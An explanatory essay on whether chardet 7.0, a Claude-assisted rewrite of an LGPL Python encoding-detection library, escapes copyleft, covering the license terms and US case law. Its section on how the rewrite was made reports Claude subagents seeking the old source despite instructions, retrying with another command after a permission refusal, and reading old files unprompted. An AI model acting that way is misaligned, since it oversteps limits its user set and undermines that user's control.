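# Whether an AI-assisted rewrite like chardet 7.0 escapes the original's copyleft license

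## The chardet dispute and what the LGPL requires

chardet is a library for the programming language Python that guesses which character encoding a piece of text uses. Mark Pilgrim, a programmer and author of several books on Python, published it in 2006 under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL). The LGPL is a copyleft license: anyone who distributes a modified version of the library must do so under the LGPL again. In March 2026 the library's maintainer, Dan Blanchard, released version 7.0.0, which he had rewritten from scratch with Anthropic's AI model Claude, and put it under the MIT license, a permissive license that allows reuse on almost any terms, closed products included. Pilgrim, who had left the public internet fifteen years earlier, came back to object that nobody had the right to do this.

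### What the library does and where it came from

Computers store text as bytes, and an encoding is the table that turns bytes into characters. The two bytes written C4 E3 in hexadecimal stand for the Chinese character 你 in the encoding GB2312 and for the letters Äã in the Western European encoding Latin-1. Text often arrives with its encoding unlabeled or mislabeled. chardet takes the bytes and returns its best guess at the encoding, with a confidence figure. In the *Frequently asked questions* for Universal Encoding Detector, the library's longer name, Pilgrim compared the task to "cracking a code when you don't have the decryption key". Detection is possible because certain encodings go with certain languages, and in any language some sequences of characters turn up constantly and others never. Blanchard says the library is downloaded over 130 million times a month.

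Chardet's detection method came from Netscape. Two of its engineers, Li and Momoi (2002), described the method in *A composite approach to language/encoding detection*, and the company's C++ code went into the source of the Mozilla browser. Pilgrim translated that code into Python. He kept the original programmers' comments, and he kept as much of the structure as he could so that he could follow Mozilla's later changes. The copyright notices that Debian, a Linux distribution, reproduces with its chardet package name Netscape as the initial developer and list Pilgrim as a contributor for the "port to Python".

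Mozilla's detector came with a choice of three licenses: the Mozilla Public License 1.1, the ordinary GNU General Public License (GPL) and the LGPL, version 2.1 or later. Recipients could pass the code on under the LGPL alone by deleting the other two from the notice, and Pilgrim listed only the LGPL in his notices. All three are copyleft licenses of varying strength, so Pilgrim could not have chosen MIT for his port either. He owned his additions to Netscape's work but could use the rest only on Netscape's terms.

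chardet's *Changelog* (2026) dates the first release, version 1.0, to 23 December 2006, but Pilgrim's own record, Universal Encoding Detector's *Revision history* (2009), gives 10 January 2006. Pilgrim's date must be closer, since Seaver (2006) was already recommending the library in *Universal Encoding Detector* that March.

### From Pilgrim to Blanchard

Pilgrim released his last version, 2.0.1, in November 2009. According to Meeker's *The Chardet Controversy*, in 2011 his websites began to return error 410, which means a page is permanently gone, and he deleted his social media accounts. He also took down the project's repository. Others continued the project from their own copies, as the LGPL allowed. The changelog credits the work in version 1.1, released in July 2012, to Erik Rose and David Cramer. In October, Toshio Kuratomi restored Pilgrim's documentation and his COPYING file, which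 is where a project's license is usually kept. In December, Ian Cordasco split off a version for Python 3 called charade, which was merged back into the main project a year later.

Sources disagree about when Blanchard's involvement began. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a “clean room” implementation* (Willison, 2026) credits him with every release since 1.1. Blanchard claims every release since 2.3, which the changelog dates to October 2014. He also says he took over in 2012 after merging charade back in, but the changelog dates that merger to December 2013. Whichever date is right, by 2026 he had worked on the old code for more than a decade and had written a good deal of it.

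He had wanted to drop the LGPL for nearly as long. Willison traces the idea to a 2014 discussion on the project's issue tracker. In 2015 Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, asked Blanchard about adding chardet to the standard library, the set of modules that comes with Python, but the license ended the plan. The Python Software Foundation accepts contributions under the Academic Free License 2.1 or the Apache License 2.0, according to the published rule that Meeker quotes. She points out that MIT is not on that list either, though she doubts that it would cause trouble. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) quotes a 2021 remark in which Blanchard wrote that "we don't really have a way to relicense it", because the underlying code was LGPL.

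Version 6.0.0, still under the LGPL, came out on 22 February 2026. On 2 March, the changelog listed 7.0.0 as a "Ground-up, MIT-licensed rewrite of chardet". It kept the package name and the public API, meaning the functions that other programs call, so existing software could switch to it at the next update. It also performed much better, running 41 times as fast as 6.0.0 in its compiled form and getting 96.8% of 2,179 test files right. Blanchard says the rewrite took five days. On 4 March, Pilgrim opened issue #327 on the project's GitHub page, titled "No right to relicense this project".

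### How copyleft binds

Copyright gives the author of a program the exclusive right to copy, adapt and distribute it. Everyone else needs permission, which an open-source license gives to everyone in advance. A copyleft license adds a condition about what people must do with their own versions. Anyone who ignores that condition no longer has permission and is infringing copyright.

Under section 9 of LGPL version 2.1, reprinted in SPDX's *GNU Lesser General Public License v2.1 only*, nobody has to accept the license, since they haven't signed it, but "nothing else grants you permission to modify or distribute" the library or works derived from it. A programmer who does nothing that copyright reserves to the author needs no permission and so isn't bound by the license's conditions. Anyone may write an encoding detector that takes nothing protected from chardet and license it as they please.

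The condition's reach depends on the phrase "work based on the Library". Section 0 defines this as the library itself "or any derivative work under copyright law", meaning a work that contains all or part of the library, whether verbatim, modified, or "translated straightforwardly into another language". In US law, a derivative work is based on an earlier work and takes some of its protected expression. Copyright does not protect the earlier work's ideas and functions. Because the LGPL's definition relies on copyright law instead of setting its own test, it doesn't cover a program that a court holds is not a derivative work.

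Under the LGPL's wording about translation, however, replacing every line of a program does not free it from the license if the replacement is a straightforward translation. Pilgrim's own port from C++ to Python was plainly a work based on Mozilla's because it carried over the structure and comments, even though the two languages look very different. Corbet makes the same point by imagining that a language model has translated chardet into Lisp. The result would share very little text with the original, but most people would still call it derived.

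If a program does fall within the definition, section 2(c) requires its distributor to license "the whole of the work" under the LGPL, at no charge, to everyone. This includes the parts the distributor wrote, so long as they are distributed as part of the whole. Under section 5, however, a program that merely calls the library is a "work that uses the Library" and falls outside the license while it stands alone. Section 6 lets a company ship the two together under its own terms, provided that customers can get the library's source, modify the product for their own use, and reverse-engineer it to debug those changes. This concession makes the license "Lesser". Companies could always build old chardet (versions 1.0 to 6.0.0) into closed products, but they could not distribute an improved chardet and keep the improvements closed.

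The MIT license, which readers quoted under Corbet's article, lets anyone use, copy, modify, distribute, sublicense and sell the software if they keep the copyright and permission notices with every copy or substantial portion. 0BSD, to which Blanchard moved the project three weeks after the release, removes that condition. The LGPL also allows some license changes. Section 3 lets a recipient switch a copy to the ordinary GPL, which is stricter, and the words "or any later version" in Pilgrim's notices allow a move to a newer LGPL. For anyone who wants to put parts of the library into a program with incompatible terms, section 14 only advises writing to the author for permission.

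The LGPL covers copying, distribution and modification, and section 0 puts all other activities outside its scope. Studying a library's source therefore breaks no condition, and no clause bars a reader or former maintainer from writing a rival. Under section 9, Blanchard accepted the license each time he published a release of old chardet, but its terms cover only that library and works based on it. They don't apply to other code he writes. Ten years of familiarity with the source can still matter a great deal as evidence of copying.

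### Why a maintainer cannot simply change the license

Contributors keep the copyright in the code they wrote unless they sign it away, so running a project does not make anyone the owner of its code. Under section 10 of the LGPL, every recipient gets a license from the original licensor, not from whoever publishes the latest version. Relicensing a project (releasing it under a different license) therefore requires the consent of everyone whose copyrightable code is still in it.

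*Eight Years Later, LLVM Puts Relicensing to Bed* (Hall, 2026) shows how laborious it is to get contributors' permission for a license change. LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, was only moving from one permissive license to another. Its foundation began asking past contributors for permission in 2018 and decided to stop in November 2026. By then, more than 99.5% of all lines ever contributed were under the new license, too short for copyright to apply, or no longer in the repository. The foundation does not expect ever to reach 100%.

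Blanchard had good reason to be pessimistic in 2021 about getting everyone's agreement to relicense old chardet. The list would have begun with whoever now holds Netscape's rights, followed by Pilgrim, who didn't respond to anyone for most of those years. After them come Cordasco, Rose, Cramer, Kuratomi and many others who added a detector for Korean or fixed a bug with byte-order marks. Some contributions may be too small to require consent. But the changelog credits Turkish detection to "queeup" and support for a Japanese encoding to "hashy", and it is hard to get signatures from people identified only by username.

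The LLVM count also shows the option he eventually took, which was to replace the old code. A project doesn't need permission to relicense code that is no longer in its repository. Programmers have long replaced the contributions of people who refuse or can't be found, and chardet 7 does the same to an entire library at once. This works only if the replacement carries over no protected expression from the old code.

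### The objection and the reply

Pilgrim thanked the maintainers, then called the change "an explicit violation of the LGPL" because modified LGPL code must stay under the same license. He considered Blanchard's description of 7.0.0 as a complete rewrite irrelevant, since the maintainers had had "ample exposure" to the original. He argued that this was therefore not a clean-room reimplementation, in which one team describes what a program does and another, which never sees the source, writes a new program from the description. He added that using "a fancy code generator" gave the maintainers no additional rights.

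Blanchard conceded that he had known the old code for over a decade and that the separation a clean room calls for "did not exist here". But he argued that a clean room "is a means to an end, not the end itself". Its purpose is to make sure that the new code does not derive from the old, and he thought he could show this directly with a plagiarism detector, which found almost nothing in common between 7.0.0 and earlier releases. He described starting in an empty repository, telling Claude to base nothing on LGPL or GPL code, and reviewing and testing every piece of the result. (He later documented that Claude had read several old files during the rewrite.) He concluded that 7.0 is "an independent work, not a derivative of the LGPL-licensed codebase".

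Pilgrim is right about what the license requires of modified code, but he assumes that chardet 7 is modified code, and exposure to the original doesn't by itself make it so. Blanchard is right that the outcome matters more than the procedure, but he measured shared text, and the license's definition in section 0 also covers a translation that shares hardly any text with the original.

Several specialists have leaned towards Blanchard. Richard Fontana, a co-author of version 3 of both the GPL and the LGPL, wrote that he saw no basis for requiring the LGPL, because nobody, including Pilgrim, had identified copyrightable material that survived into 7.0.0 or offered another workable theory of violation. Meeker, an open-source lawyer, thinks this analysis is probably right as far as copyright goes. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that enforces copyleft licenses, was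 more guarded. Posting as bkuhn, he announced a long study of the case and advised anyone using chardet commercially to call a lawyer in the meantime. Beasley (2026), who packages the library for the Linux distribution Fedora, said he could stay on 6.0.0 for quite a while.

### What decides it

The LGPL applies to chardet 7 only if the new version contains protected expression from the old one. If it doesn't, Blanchard needed nobody's consent to release it under MIT. If it does, he had no authority to offer that material under MIT, and section 2(c) would require the LGPL for the whole library, including the new parts. Under section 8, his attempt to license it otherwise would be void and would end his own rights to the old code.

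The answer depends on which old files Claude had available, what a court would compare after setting aside ideas and elements dictated by the task, and how much a low similarity score can establish. It also matters that Blanchard had long known the code and that Claude's training data very probably included chardet. Even if a court found that protected expression survived in the rewrite, fair use might excuse the copying in the United States, and a European court would apply different statutes.

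A separate question is whether Blanchard had anything to license. If code that Claude wrote has no copyright, the MIT license on it may have no effect, because no one would need Blanchard's permission to use it. That alone would not help Pilgrim. Code with no copyright of its own can still infringe someone else's, but he would still have to show that it contains some of the original's expression.

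## How the rewrite was made and which old files Claude read

Blanchard replied to Pilgrim in early March 2026 that he had started "in an empty repository with no access to the old source tree", as Willison quotes him. Weeks later, Blanchard published the transcripts of his sessions with Claude and a log of every time the model had accessed old chardet. The repository did start out empty, but he was wrong about having no access to the old source. Claude read five of the library's old source files during the rewrite, three of them because Blanchard told it to.

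The log covers Claude's context, which is the text a model can read while it writes. Claude also learned a good deal about chardet in training, but its recall of the code is patchy, and a model is far more likely to reproduce a file word for word when the file is in its context.

### The plan and the instructions

The rewrite began on 25 February, three days after the release of version 6.0.0. Blanchard had typed a list of thirteen requirements on his phone. The new library had to keep the old name and public API and be "Not based on any GPL or LGPL code". Most of the other items concern accuracy, speed, memory and the source of the training data. One rules out "tons of large dict literals" because Python takes very long to import them. Old chardet stored its language statistics that way, so Blanchard plainly had its faults in mind. But the list hardly covers how detection should work.

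Blanchard used superpowers, an add-on for Claude Code, to turn the list into a design document. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can read and edit files and run commands. The document set out the architecture he wanted, and a detailed plan followed from it. According to Willison, the plan went through the rewrite stage by stage, with the tests first and the replacement code after them. He put both documents in the public repository, where anyone can compare them with the result.

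He used Claude mainly for speed. In an interview, elvex's *He rewrote chardet with Claude. The internet blew up. Here's his take* (2026), he recalls reading that a company had rewritten the web framework Next.js in a couple of weeks and thinking he could surely do the same with chardet. He also knew people would distrust anything he typed himself after a decade with the old code. He reasoned that if Claude wrote the code from his specifications, the detailed choices would not come from his "muscle memory". He calls the arrangement only an approximation of a clean room, though Meeker ranks it among the more conscientious efforts she has seen.

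Besides ruling out LGPL and GPL code, Blanchard told Claude not to look at the existing chardet source. He did let it use the old test data, sample files that he and Pilgrim had mostly downloaded from the internet. Debian's copyright record for the package describes these files as gathered over time from random places, mostly without detailed copyright information. Blanchard told elvex that the files belong to their publishers and that the LGPL never applied to them. They may raise their own copyright questions, but they contain none of chardet's detection code. Claude could use them to check whether the new library identified each file correctly, without seeing how the old one had done it.

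Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command, unless the user has approved that command in advance. Blanchard had pre-approved only commands for git, the tool that records a project's history. Despite this cautious setting, Claude could still have obtained the old code, because Blanchard could approve any other request and git itself can download a public repository. He admits that he should have set stricter limits, and says he didn't because he never expected Claude to look for the old code.

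### What Claude read

On the first day, while Claude was working on the design, one of its subagents (helper agents that the model starts for part of a task) tried to list every file in the copy of old chardet on Blanchard's computer. Blanchard refused permission and interrupted the session. The subagent tried again with a different command, and he refused again. He then moved the empty repository to a location that shared no parent folder with the old code, and Claude stopped searching for the old code in this way. None of the old source had entered Claude's context.

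Moving the folder protected only the copy on his own disk. The same files were on GitHub, and Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* that an agent writing the new code can also read the original whenever it is public.

Later that day Blanchard himself told Claude to fetch charsets.py, which lists encodings and their properties. These include the "era" that version 6.0.0 assigned to each encoding, such as MODERN_WEB or LEGACY_REGIONAL. Programs can use eras to limit which encodings the detector considers. Blanchard wanted chardet 7 to classify encodings as 6.0.0 did, and two sessions on 25 February dealt with this. The new library adopted 6.0.0's era assignments. Willison had spotted the file in the published plan on 5 March, well before the log came out.

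In another session that day, Blanchard pointed Claude to two more files. The first, create_language_model.py, used sample text converted into each encoding to compute old chardet's figures on which bytes tend to follow one another. Blanchard told Claude that he had written all of it and was "comfortable with you looking at it for inspiration". The second, languages.py, records which languages go with which encodings. He warned Claude not to copy its code but added that "the data that file encodes is relevant".

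The new library took its pairing of languages and encodings, a table of character substitutions, and rules for breaking up Vietnamese letters from these two files. The table replaces characters that turn up in modern text but are missing from many old encodings, so a curly quotation mark, for example, becomes a straight one. Blanchard acknowledges that the character pairs are identical in the old and new code, and explains that they are facts about encodings with only one right answer. That is convincing for quotation marks, but an em dash could become one hyphen or two, so a long table of this kind may involve some judgment. The code around the table is different, since old chardet made the substitutions inside a function with a chain of conditions, while chardet 7 stores them as constants.

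On 26 February, Blanchard asked Claude to extend a benchmarking script to run against versions 5.2.0 and 6.0.0. Claude read \_\_init\_\_.py, the file that defines the functions other programs call, to find out which parameters those versions accept. Blanchard hadn't mentioned the file. Blanchard says Claude took only the parameters' names, types and default values.

Claude's most serious exposure to the old code came on 27 February. Blanchard wanted chardet 7 to accept four parameters that programs written for 6.0.0 might still pass to it. He didn't tell Claude to consult the old source. One subagent fetched the published documentation. Another, sent to research the old parameters, led to Claude reading \_\_init\_\_.py and all 567 lines of universaldetector.py through a connector to GitHub. In old chardet, universaldetector.py ran the whole detection process. It fed the incoming bytes to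 "probers", which each test for an encoding or a family of encodings, and compared their confidence scores at the end. Blanchard doesn't explain whether he approved the request to read the files or was never asked.

The subagents reported the name and value (0.20) of the minimum confidence threshold, the entries of a table called LEGACY_MAP that replaces older encoding names with modern ones, the default behavior of one parameter, and the names of the class's public attributes and functions. Claude then wrote the compatibility code. Part of that code does very little. According to chardet's changelog, 7.0.0 accepts two of the old settings, LanguageFilter and chunk_size, but ignores them and gives a warning. Blanchard also says the compatibility work had bugs that took weeks to fix. This slightly favors his case, because a copy of the old file would probably have matched the old behavior better.

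He told elvex that Claude had looked at the old file in "a final pass after it wrote everything", and that nobody should object to comparing two programs once both exist. That fairly describes the work on the detection engine, which he says was finished and committed (saved to the project's history) two days earlier. But it doesn't fit the compatibility code, which Claude wrote with the old file in its context.

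When Blanchard later compared universaldetector.py with its counterpart in chardet 7, detector.py, he found two substantive overlaps apart from the interface he had kept on purpose. One was a table of equivalent encodings, which appears to be the LEGACY_MAP that the subagents had just read. The other was a way of recognizing UTF-16 and UTF-32 by counting null bytes. He thinks the task dictated both. To show that the engine came first, he lists separate commits for its components. None of the commits he names is for UTF-16 or UTF-32 detection, which the changelog lists as one of the new library's twelve stages, though it may well be part of another commit. Readers can check the public history to see whether Claude wrote the null-byte code before or after it read the old file.

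Blanchard cannot defend Claude's reading of the files on 25 February by saying the engine was already finished, because Claude was writing it that day. He has to rely on what those files contain and on having written them himself.

### What stayed out, and how far to trust the log

According to Blanchard, Claude never opened the files that do most of the detecting, including the individual probers, the state machines that check whether a byte sequence is valid in a given encoding, the frequency tables for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and the prober for encodings that use escape sequences. Claude didn't read the language models either, but it searched them for character set names, so a few of their lines may have entered its context. It also ran old versions of chardet to see what they returned and read bug reports that mentioned the names of old files.

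Blanchard concludes that none of the core detection code entered Claude's context. This is true of the probers, but on 27 February Claude did have universaldetector.py in its context, the file that coordinated the other parts of old chardet. It contained the logic for choosing probers and comparing their scores, the tables of byte-order marks (special bytes at the start of a file that reveal its encoding), and the state machine that sorted the input. Blanchard concedes that the file contained patterns that went back to Mozilla.

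All this is Blanchard's own account, and he has an obvious interest in it. But he says he redacted nothing, and anyone can check his descriptions against the transcripts. He also disclosed himself that Claude had read universaldetector.py, which he probably wouldn't have done if he had been trying to hide the worst of it. An outsider would have more trouble noticing a missing session. Blanchard told elvex that his session history was scattered over several directories because he kept renaming folders, and that he had Claude assemble it into a timeline and flag every outside file.

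His summary of the log is less reliable than the log. At the top of his post, he writes that subagents read old source code in three sessions despite his instructions. The log lists five sessions in which Claude read old source code, and he had asked for it in three of them, so the summary overstates how far Claude went against his instructions.

The log narrows down which old text Claude could have copied from its context, but no transcript can show what Blanchard brought to the design from memory. A person who knows a program well can pass on its structure without opening a file.

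### Who wrote the files

Blanchard says he wrote the files he handed over, so he can license them however he wants. In principle he is right, because contributors keep the copyright in what they wrote and may also offer the same code on different terms. One reader of Corbet's article gives the example of a programmer who adds a small function to a GPL project. The programmer can still use that function in a closed product or sell a commercial license to it. Section 2 of the LGPL also allows this if the part is a separate work, not derived from the library, and is distributed on its own.

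The files from 25 February fit this description fairly well. Blanchard made all 31 commits to create_language_model.py and all nine to charsets.py. He made 14 of the 17 commits to languages.py, and he says the other three only fixed typos and type annotations. chardet's changelog credits him with the feature that introduced the eras and doesn't mark it as written with Claude, so he should be able to rely on copyright as its human author. An employer could own code he wrote as part of his job, but he says he maintains chardet in his spare time. His ownership matters most for the eras, because classifying an encoding as modern or legacy is partly a matter of judgment and he can't defend that table simply by calling it a list of facts. If the judgment was his, he could reuse it without asking anyone.

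Commit counts show only who submitted changes, and someone can submit a new file that borrows heavily from an old one. Nobody appears to have shown that this happened with any of the three.

The argument is much weaker for universaldetector.py. Blanchard reports that git's "blame" command attributes 510 of the 567 lines to him, 32 to Pilgrim and 25 to other contributors, but the command only finds the last person who changed each line. If Pilgrim wrote a line in 2006 and Blanchard later renamed a variable in it, the command attributes the whole line to Blanchard. Blanchard made many changes of this kind. The chardet changelog credits him with modernizing the naming conventions in version 3.0.0, for example by changing mTypicalPositiveRatio to typical_positive_ratio. Another reader of Corbet's article pointed out that adding a "Hello world" comment to the end of every line would remove the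 original author from the results entirely.

In Blanchard's own figures for the whole library, the command credits Pilgrim with all 7,188 lines of version 1.0 but only 2,999 in charade 1.0.0, the Python 3 version of 2012. Yet when he compared successive releases over that period using the plagiarism detector JPlag, each pair had at least about 82% in common. Some of Pilgrim's lines were no doubt deleted or properly rewritten, but many others probably changed just enough for the command to credit them to someone else.

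US copyright law gives the author of a derivative work rights only in what that author added, which stays separate from the material it was built on. If Blanchard wrote a new method from scratch and put it into universaldetector.py, he can take it out again and license it under MIT. If he reworked one of Pilgrim's methods line by line, his version may still contain Pilgrim's expression, or Netscape's, and he can't license that part on his own, regardless of the line count. So the last person to change a line doesn't necessarily own it. But a copyright claim does require that some protected expression remain. A "copyleft maximalist", as sketched by a reader of Corbet's article, would go too far in arguing that every edit derives from the version before it, and that a file therefore stays under its license even after someone has replaced the last original line.

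So it matters less who wrote most of universaldetector.py than who wrote the parts that reached chardet 7. The most recognizable of these is LEGACY_MAP, which Blanchard has a good claim to have written. It belongs to a feature for renaming legacy encodings that chardet's changelog credits to him in version 5.1.0, and a self-contained table of that kind is easy to separate from the code around it. He can't say the same of the logic that chose the probers and compared their scores, since by his own account it came from Mozilla. For that logic, he relies on chardet 7 having no probers, only a sequence of stages that narrow down the candidates. If anything protected passed from the old file into the new library on 27 February, it is most likely in the compatibility code.

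## Whether chardet 7 is a derivative work under US law

If Pilgrim or another copyright holder sued in the United States, the log of what Claude read would prove only part of the case. Under *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc* (Walker, 1992), the plaintiff, who bears the burden of proof throughout, must establish ownership of a valid copyright and copying by the defendant. To decide whether there was copying, a court asks whether the defendant actually used the original, which lawyers call copying in fact, and then whether the defendant took enough protected expression to infringe. Plaintiffs seldom have direct evidence of copying in fact, so they usually prove access, meaning an opportunity to see the original, and point to similarities that coincidence doesn't easily explain.

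Pilgrim would have little trouble proving copying in fact, because Blanchard published transcripts in which Claude reads the original code. Ownership is a harder issue. Pilgrim owns only his additions to Netscape's program, and *Source code for chardet.universaldetector* also credits Shy Shalom with C code. Whoever now holds Netscape's rights would own any claim over Netscape's part of the design.

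Most of the dispute is therefore about protected expression, which three provisions of the Copyright Act (Title 17 of the United States Code) govern. Section 106(2) gives the copyright owner the exclusive right to "prepare derivative works". Section 101 defines a derivative work as "a work based upon one or more preexisting works", lists examples such as translations, film versions and abridgments, and adds "any other form in which a work may be recast, transformed, or adapted". Section 102(b) excludes from protection any "idea, procedure, process, system, method of operation, concept, principle, or discovery", no matter how the author describes or embodies it. An encoding detector consists mostly of methods, so the answer depends heavily on what protected expression remains in old chardet after those methods are excluded.

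### The Altai case

*Altai* also concerned a rewrite. Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, translated the program's requests for whichever of three operating systems the machine ran, so the rest of the program didn't have to change. In 1984 a rival, Altai, hired a programmer who had worked on ADAPTER. Without telling anyone at Altai, he brought the source code with him and used it to write a similar component called OSCAR. About 30% of OSCAR's code came from ADAPTER.

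Altai learned of the copying when Computer Associates sued in 1988. It locked away the ADAPTER code, excluded the programmer from the rewrite, and had eight others who had never worked on OSCAR replace the copied parts, using a description of the operating system services involved. The rewrite took about six months. The trial court awarded $364,444 over the old version, OSCAR 3.4, and Altai accepted liability for it. Computer Associates argued that the rewritten version, OSCAR 3.5, also infringed because it kept ADAPTER's structure, even though the copied code was gone.

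The appeals court agreed that copyright can protect a program's structure, just as it protects a novel's plot against someone who changes every sentence. The court set out a three-step test for deciding how much of the structure copyright protects: abstraction, filtration and comparison.

In the abstraction step, a court retraces the designer's work backwards, level by level, from the original program's code to its ultimate purpose. The trial judge in *Altai* used five levels: object code (the ones and zeros the machine runs), source code, parameter lists (the information that parts of the program pass to each other), the services required from the operating system, and the general outline.

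In the filtration step, the court then removes whatever copyright doesn't cover at each level. It first removes ideas and any expression nearly essential to them. If a task can be done efficiently in only one or two ways, the expression "merges" with the idea and anyone may use it. The court also removes anything from the public domain and anything forced on the programmer by outside circumstances, such as the hardware, the need to work with other programs, industry demands and accepted programming practice.

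In the last step, the court compares what remains of the plaintiff's program with the defendant's program. It asks whether the defendant copied any of the remaining material, and how important the copied part was to the plaintiff's program as a whole.

The court found no infringement at any level of OSCAR 3.5. Almost none of its lines of code matched ADAPTER's. The lists of operating system services overlapped because the operating system and the scheduling program determined which services were needed, and the organization charts were too simple and obvious to count. A few parameter lists and macros (single instructions that set off a series of operations) resembled protected parts of ADAPTER but contributed too little to the whole program to justify a finding of infringement.

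Pilgrim's argument about "ample exposure" fares badly under this decision. The trial judge had assumed that Altai's programmers had access to ADAPTER while they wrote version 3.5, and the appeals court kept that assumption. Altai's precautions may have helped it produce clean code, but it won because the code was clean. (Computer Associates also got another chance to argue that Altai had misused its trade secrets. Nobody can make that argument about a library whose source anyone can download.)

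In the same decision, the court told judges to filter the plaintiff's program. The trial judge had filtered the defendant's instead, which the court said could lead a judge to overlook copying of a small but vital part of the original. Blanchard therefore can't win just by showing that the overlap is a tiny share of chardet 7.

### What Rimini Street adds

The LGPL's reach depends on the meaning of "derivative work". Bumatay (2024) interpreted that term in *Oracle Int'l Corp. v. Rimini St., Inc.* for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Rimini Street sells support for Oracle's PeopleSoft business software and writes updates for it. The trial court had held that these updates were derivative works even where they contained none of Oracle's code, because they worked only with PeopleSoft.

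The Ninth Circuit rejected that test. It reasoned that almost every work is "based upon" earlier ones in some sense, so the examples in section 101 must narrow the phrase. Translations, films and abridgments all contain material from the original, though they change its language, medium or length. A program, even one that extends or modifies another, is likewise derivative only if it incorporates the earlier program's protected material, "either literally or nonliterally".

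In two older video game cases, the court decided whether an add-on was a derivative work. One concerned the Game Genie, a device that fitted between a Nintendo cartridge and the console and changed single bytes of data as they passed through. The court held that it was not a derivative work because it contained no part of a Nintendo game, even though it was useless without one. In the other case, a company sold extra levels for the game Duke Nukem 3D. Its files contained none of the game's artwork and only referred to the artwork on the player's disk. The court still held that the levels were derivative because they continued the game's story with its plot, setting and characters.

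Jonathan Band, who writes on copyright, found the holding unsurprising because courts had long required copying of protected expression. Meeker (2025), in *9th Circuit Clarifies Derivative Works of Software*, thought it could change how people think about copyleft, because the GPL's claim over combined programs relies heavily on the idea that integrating code creates a derivative work. Tushnet (2024), in *Celebration on Rimini Street as it achieves significant (c)/Lanham Act victories*, pointed out that the court left nonliteral incorporation broad, since a work can incorporate another through its "total concept and feel".

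After *Rimini*, it doesn't matter that chardet 7 works wherever old chardet worked, or that Blanchard published it as the next version. Blanchard relies on the case for this, but he quotes only the requirement that a derivative program "must incorporate" the original's material and omits that nonliteral incorporation is enough. The court declined to decide which nonliteral parts of a program copyright protects, because the parties hadn't briefed the question, and noted that courts use different methods to answer it. A rewrite raises that question, so a court would still have to go through something like the steps in *Altai*.

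### Taking the two programs apart

In *Altai*, an MIT professor appointed by the trial judge explained how the programs worked. For chardet, the most detailed comparison comes from Blanchard, though anyone can check it against the source code.

At the highest level of abstraction, both libraries take bytes and return the likely encoding with a confidence figure. Copyright does not protect that function. One level down, they work quite differently.

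Old chardet gives the bytes to dozens of probers that run side by side. A prober for a multi-byte encoding contains a state machine made of two tables. One sorts the 256 possible byte values into classes, and the other gives the next state for each combination of current state and class. For example, the bytes C4 E3 encode 你 in GB2312. The UTF-8 machine accepts C4 as the start of a two-byte character but reports an error at E3, which can't be the second byte, so UTF-8 is ruled out. The GB2312 machine accepts the pair as a complete character. The remaining probers then compare the characters they have found with a table of how common each character is in Chinese, Japanese or Korean.

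Probers for single-byte encodings, such as those for Greek or Russian, rank letters by how common they are. They look up each pair of neighboring letters in a 64-by-64 table, which puts every pair into one of four categories from "negative" to "positive". Each prober keeps a running confidence score. When the input ends, the detector returns the encoding with the highest score if that score is above 0.20.

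chardet 7 has no probers. Its 7.0.0 release notes from chardet list twelve stages, and each stage either returns an answer or passes a shorter list of candidates to the next. The early stages are cheap checks for byte-order marks, UTF-16 and UTF-32, escape sequences, binary data, an encoding declared in the text's own markup, plain ASCII and valid UTF-8. The library then tries to decode the bytes in each remaining encoding with Python's own strict decoder and drops the encodings that fail. Further tests deal with Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The last candidates go to a statistical stage, followed by some final adjustments.

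The statistics are different as well. chardet 7 counts how often each of the 65,536 possible pairs of bytes occurs in the text. These counts form a long list of numbers, or vector, *x*. For every combination of language and encoding the library has a model *m*, a vector of the same length, and it scores the match by cosine similarity:

cos(*x*, *m*) = (*x* · *m*) / (‖*x*‖ ‖*m*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The denominator divides by their lengths so that a long text doesn't score higher just for being long. The result is 1 if the text and the model contain the same pairs in the same proportions and 0 if they have no pair in common. Inverse document frequency, a weighting known from search engines, makes pairs that turn up everywhere count for less. Blanchard trained the models afresh on CulturaX, a large multilingual text collection.

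Blanchard's contrast between a hierarchy of probers and a pipeline is fair for these parts, but he makes the opening stages sound more different than they are. In the old source code, UniversalDetector looks for a byte-order mark, then for UTF-16 or UTF-32 without one, then for escape sequences, and only then starts the big groups of probers. According to chardet's *How It Works*, the guide to version 7, the new library begins with the same three checks in the same order. In an older guide, chardet's *How it works*, the maintainers already described "a pipeline of probers" that works through its stages in order. If Pilgrim wanted to argue that some of the old structure survived, he should probably start with these similarities.

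### What a court would filter out

The old code checks for byte-order marks first because, according to a comment, they "are guaranteed to be correct". A detector that finds one can stop immediately, so any sensible programmer would look for it before running slower statistical analysis. Null bytes and escape sequences are also quick to check and fairly conclusive. Under *Altai*, a court should disregard the resemblance between two programs that share an efficient structure, because independent work explains it about as well as copying does.

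Blanchard supports this by pointing to three other detectors: Henri Sivonen's chardetng for Firefox, Google's Compact Encoding Detector (CED), and the detector in IBM's ICU library. According to Blanchard, all three check byte-order marks first, discard encodings in which the bytes are invalid, and rank the rest by frequency statistics.

The comparison is useful but limited. The detectors' ideas aren't all independent, since ICU drew on the paper by Li and Momoi that old chardet follows. This hardly matters for filtration, because anyone may use a published method. The bigger problem is that Blanchard compares only general techniques. He doesn't show that the other detectors also test for UTF-16 before escape sequences, and a court would want to know details like that before deciding that the order was inevitable.

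The other detectors also show that designers have choices. Sivonen accepted that chardetng would take 42% longer than CED on the same data so that the program could be smaller, and it has fewer than 3,000 lines of Rust apart from its data tables. If good detectors can differ this much, the task didn't require old chardet's system of groups and probers, and some of that system may well survive filtration as protected expression. This strengthens the copyright in old chardet but does little harm to chardet 7, which doesn't use that system.

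A court would also remove routine code and facts about encodings, such as which bytes are valid in Shift_JIS. Greenspun, explaining the test for programmers, gives the example of a procedure call that is the only way to do something through a standard library. Old chardet's comparison of the input's first bytes with the byte-order marks that Python supplies is similarly routine. So are the import statements and command-line setup that make up most of the code JPlag matched between 6.0.0 and 7.0.0.

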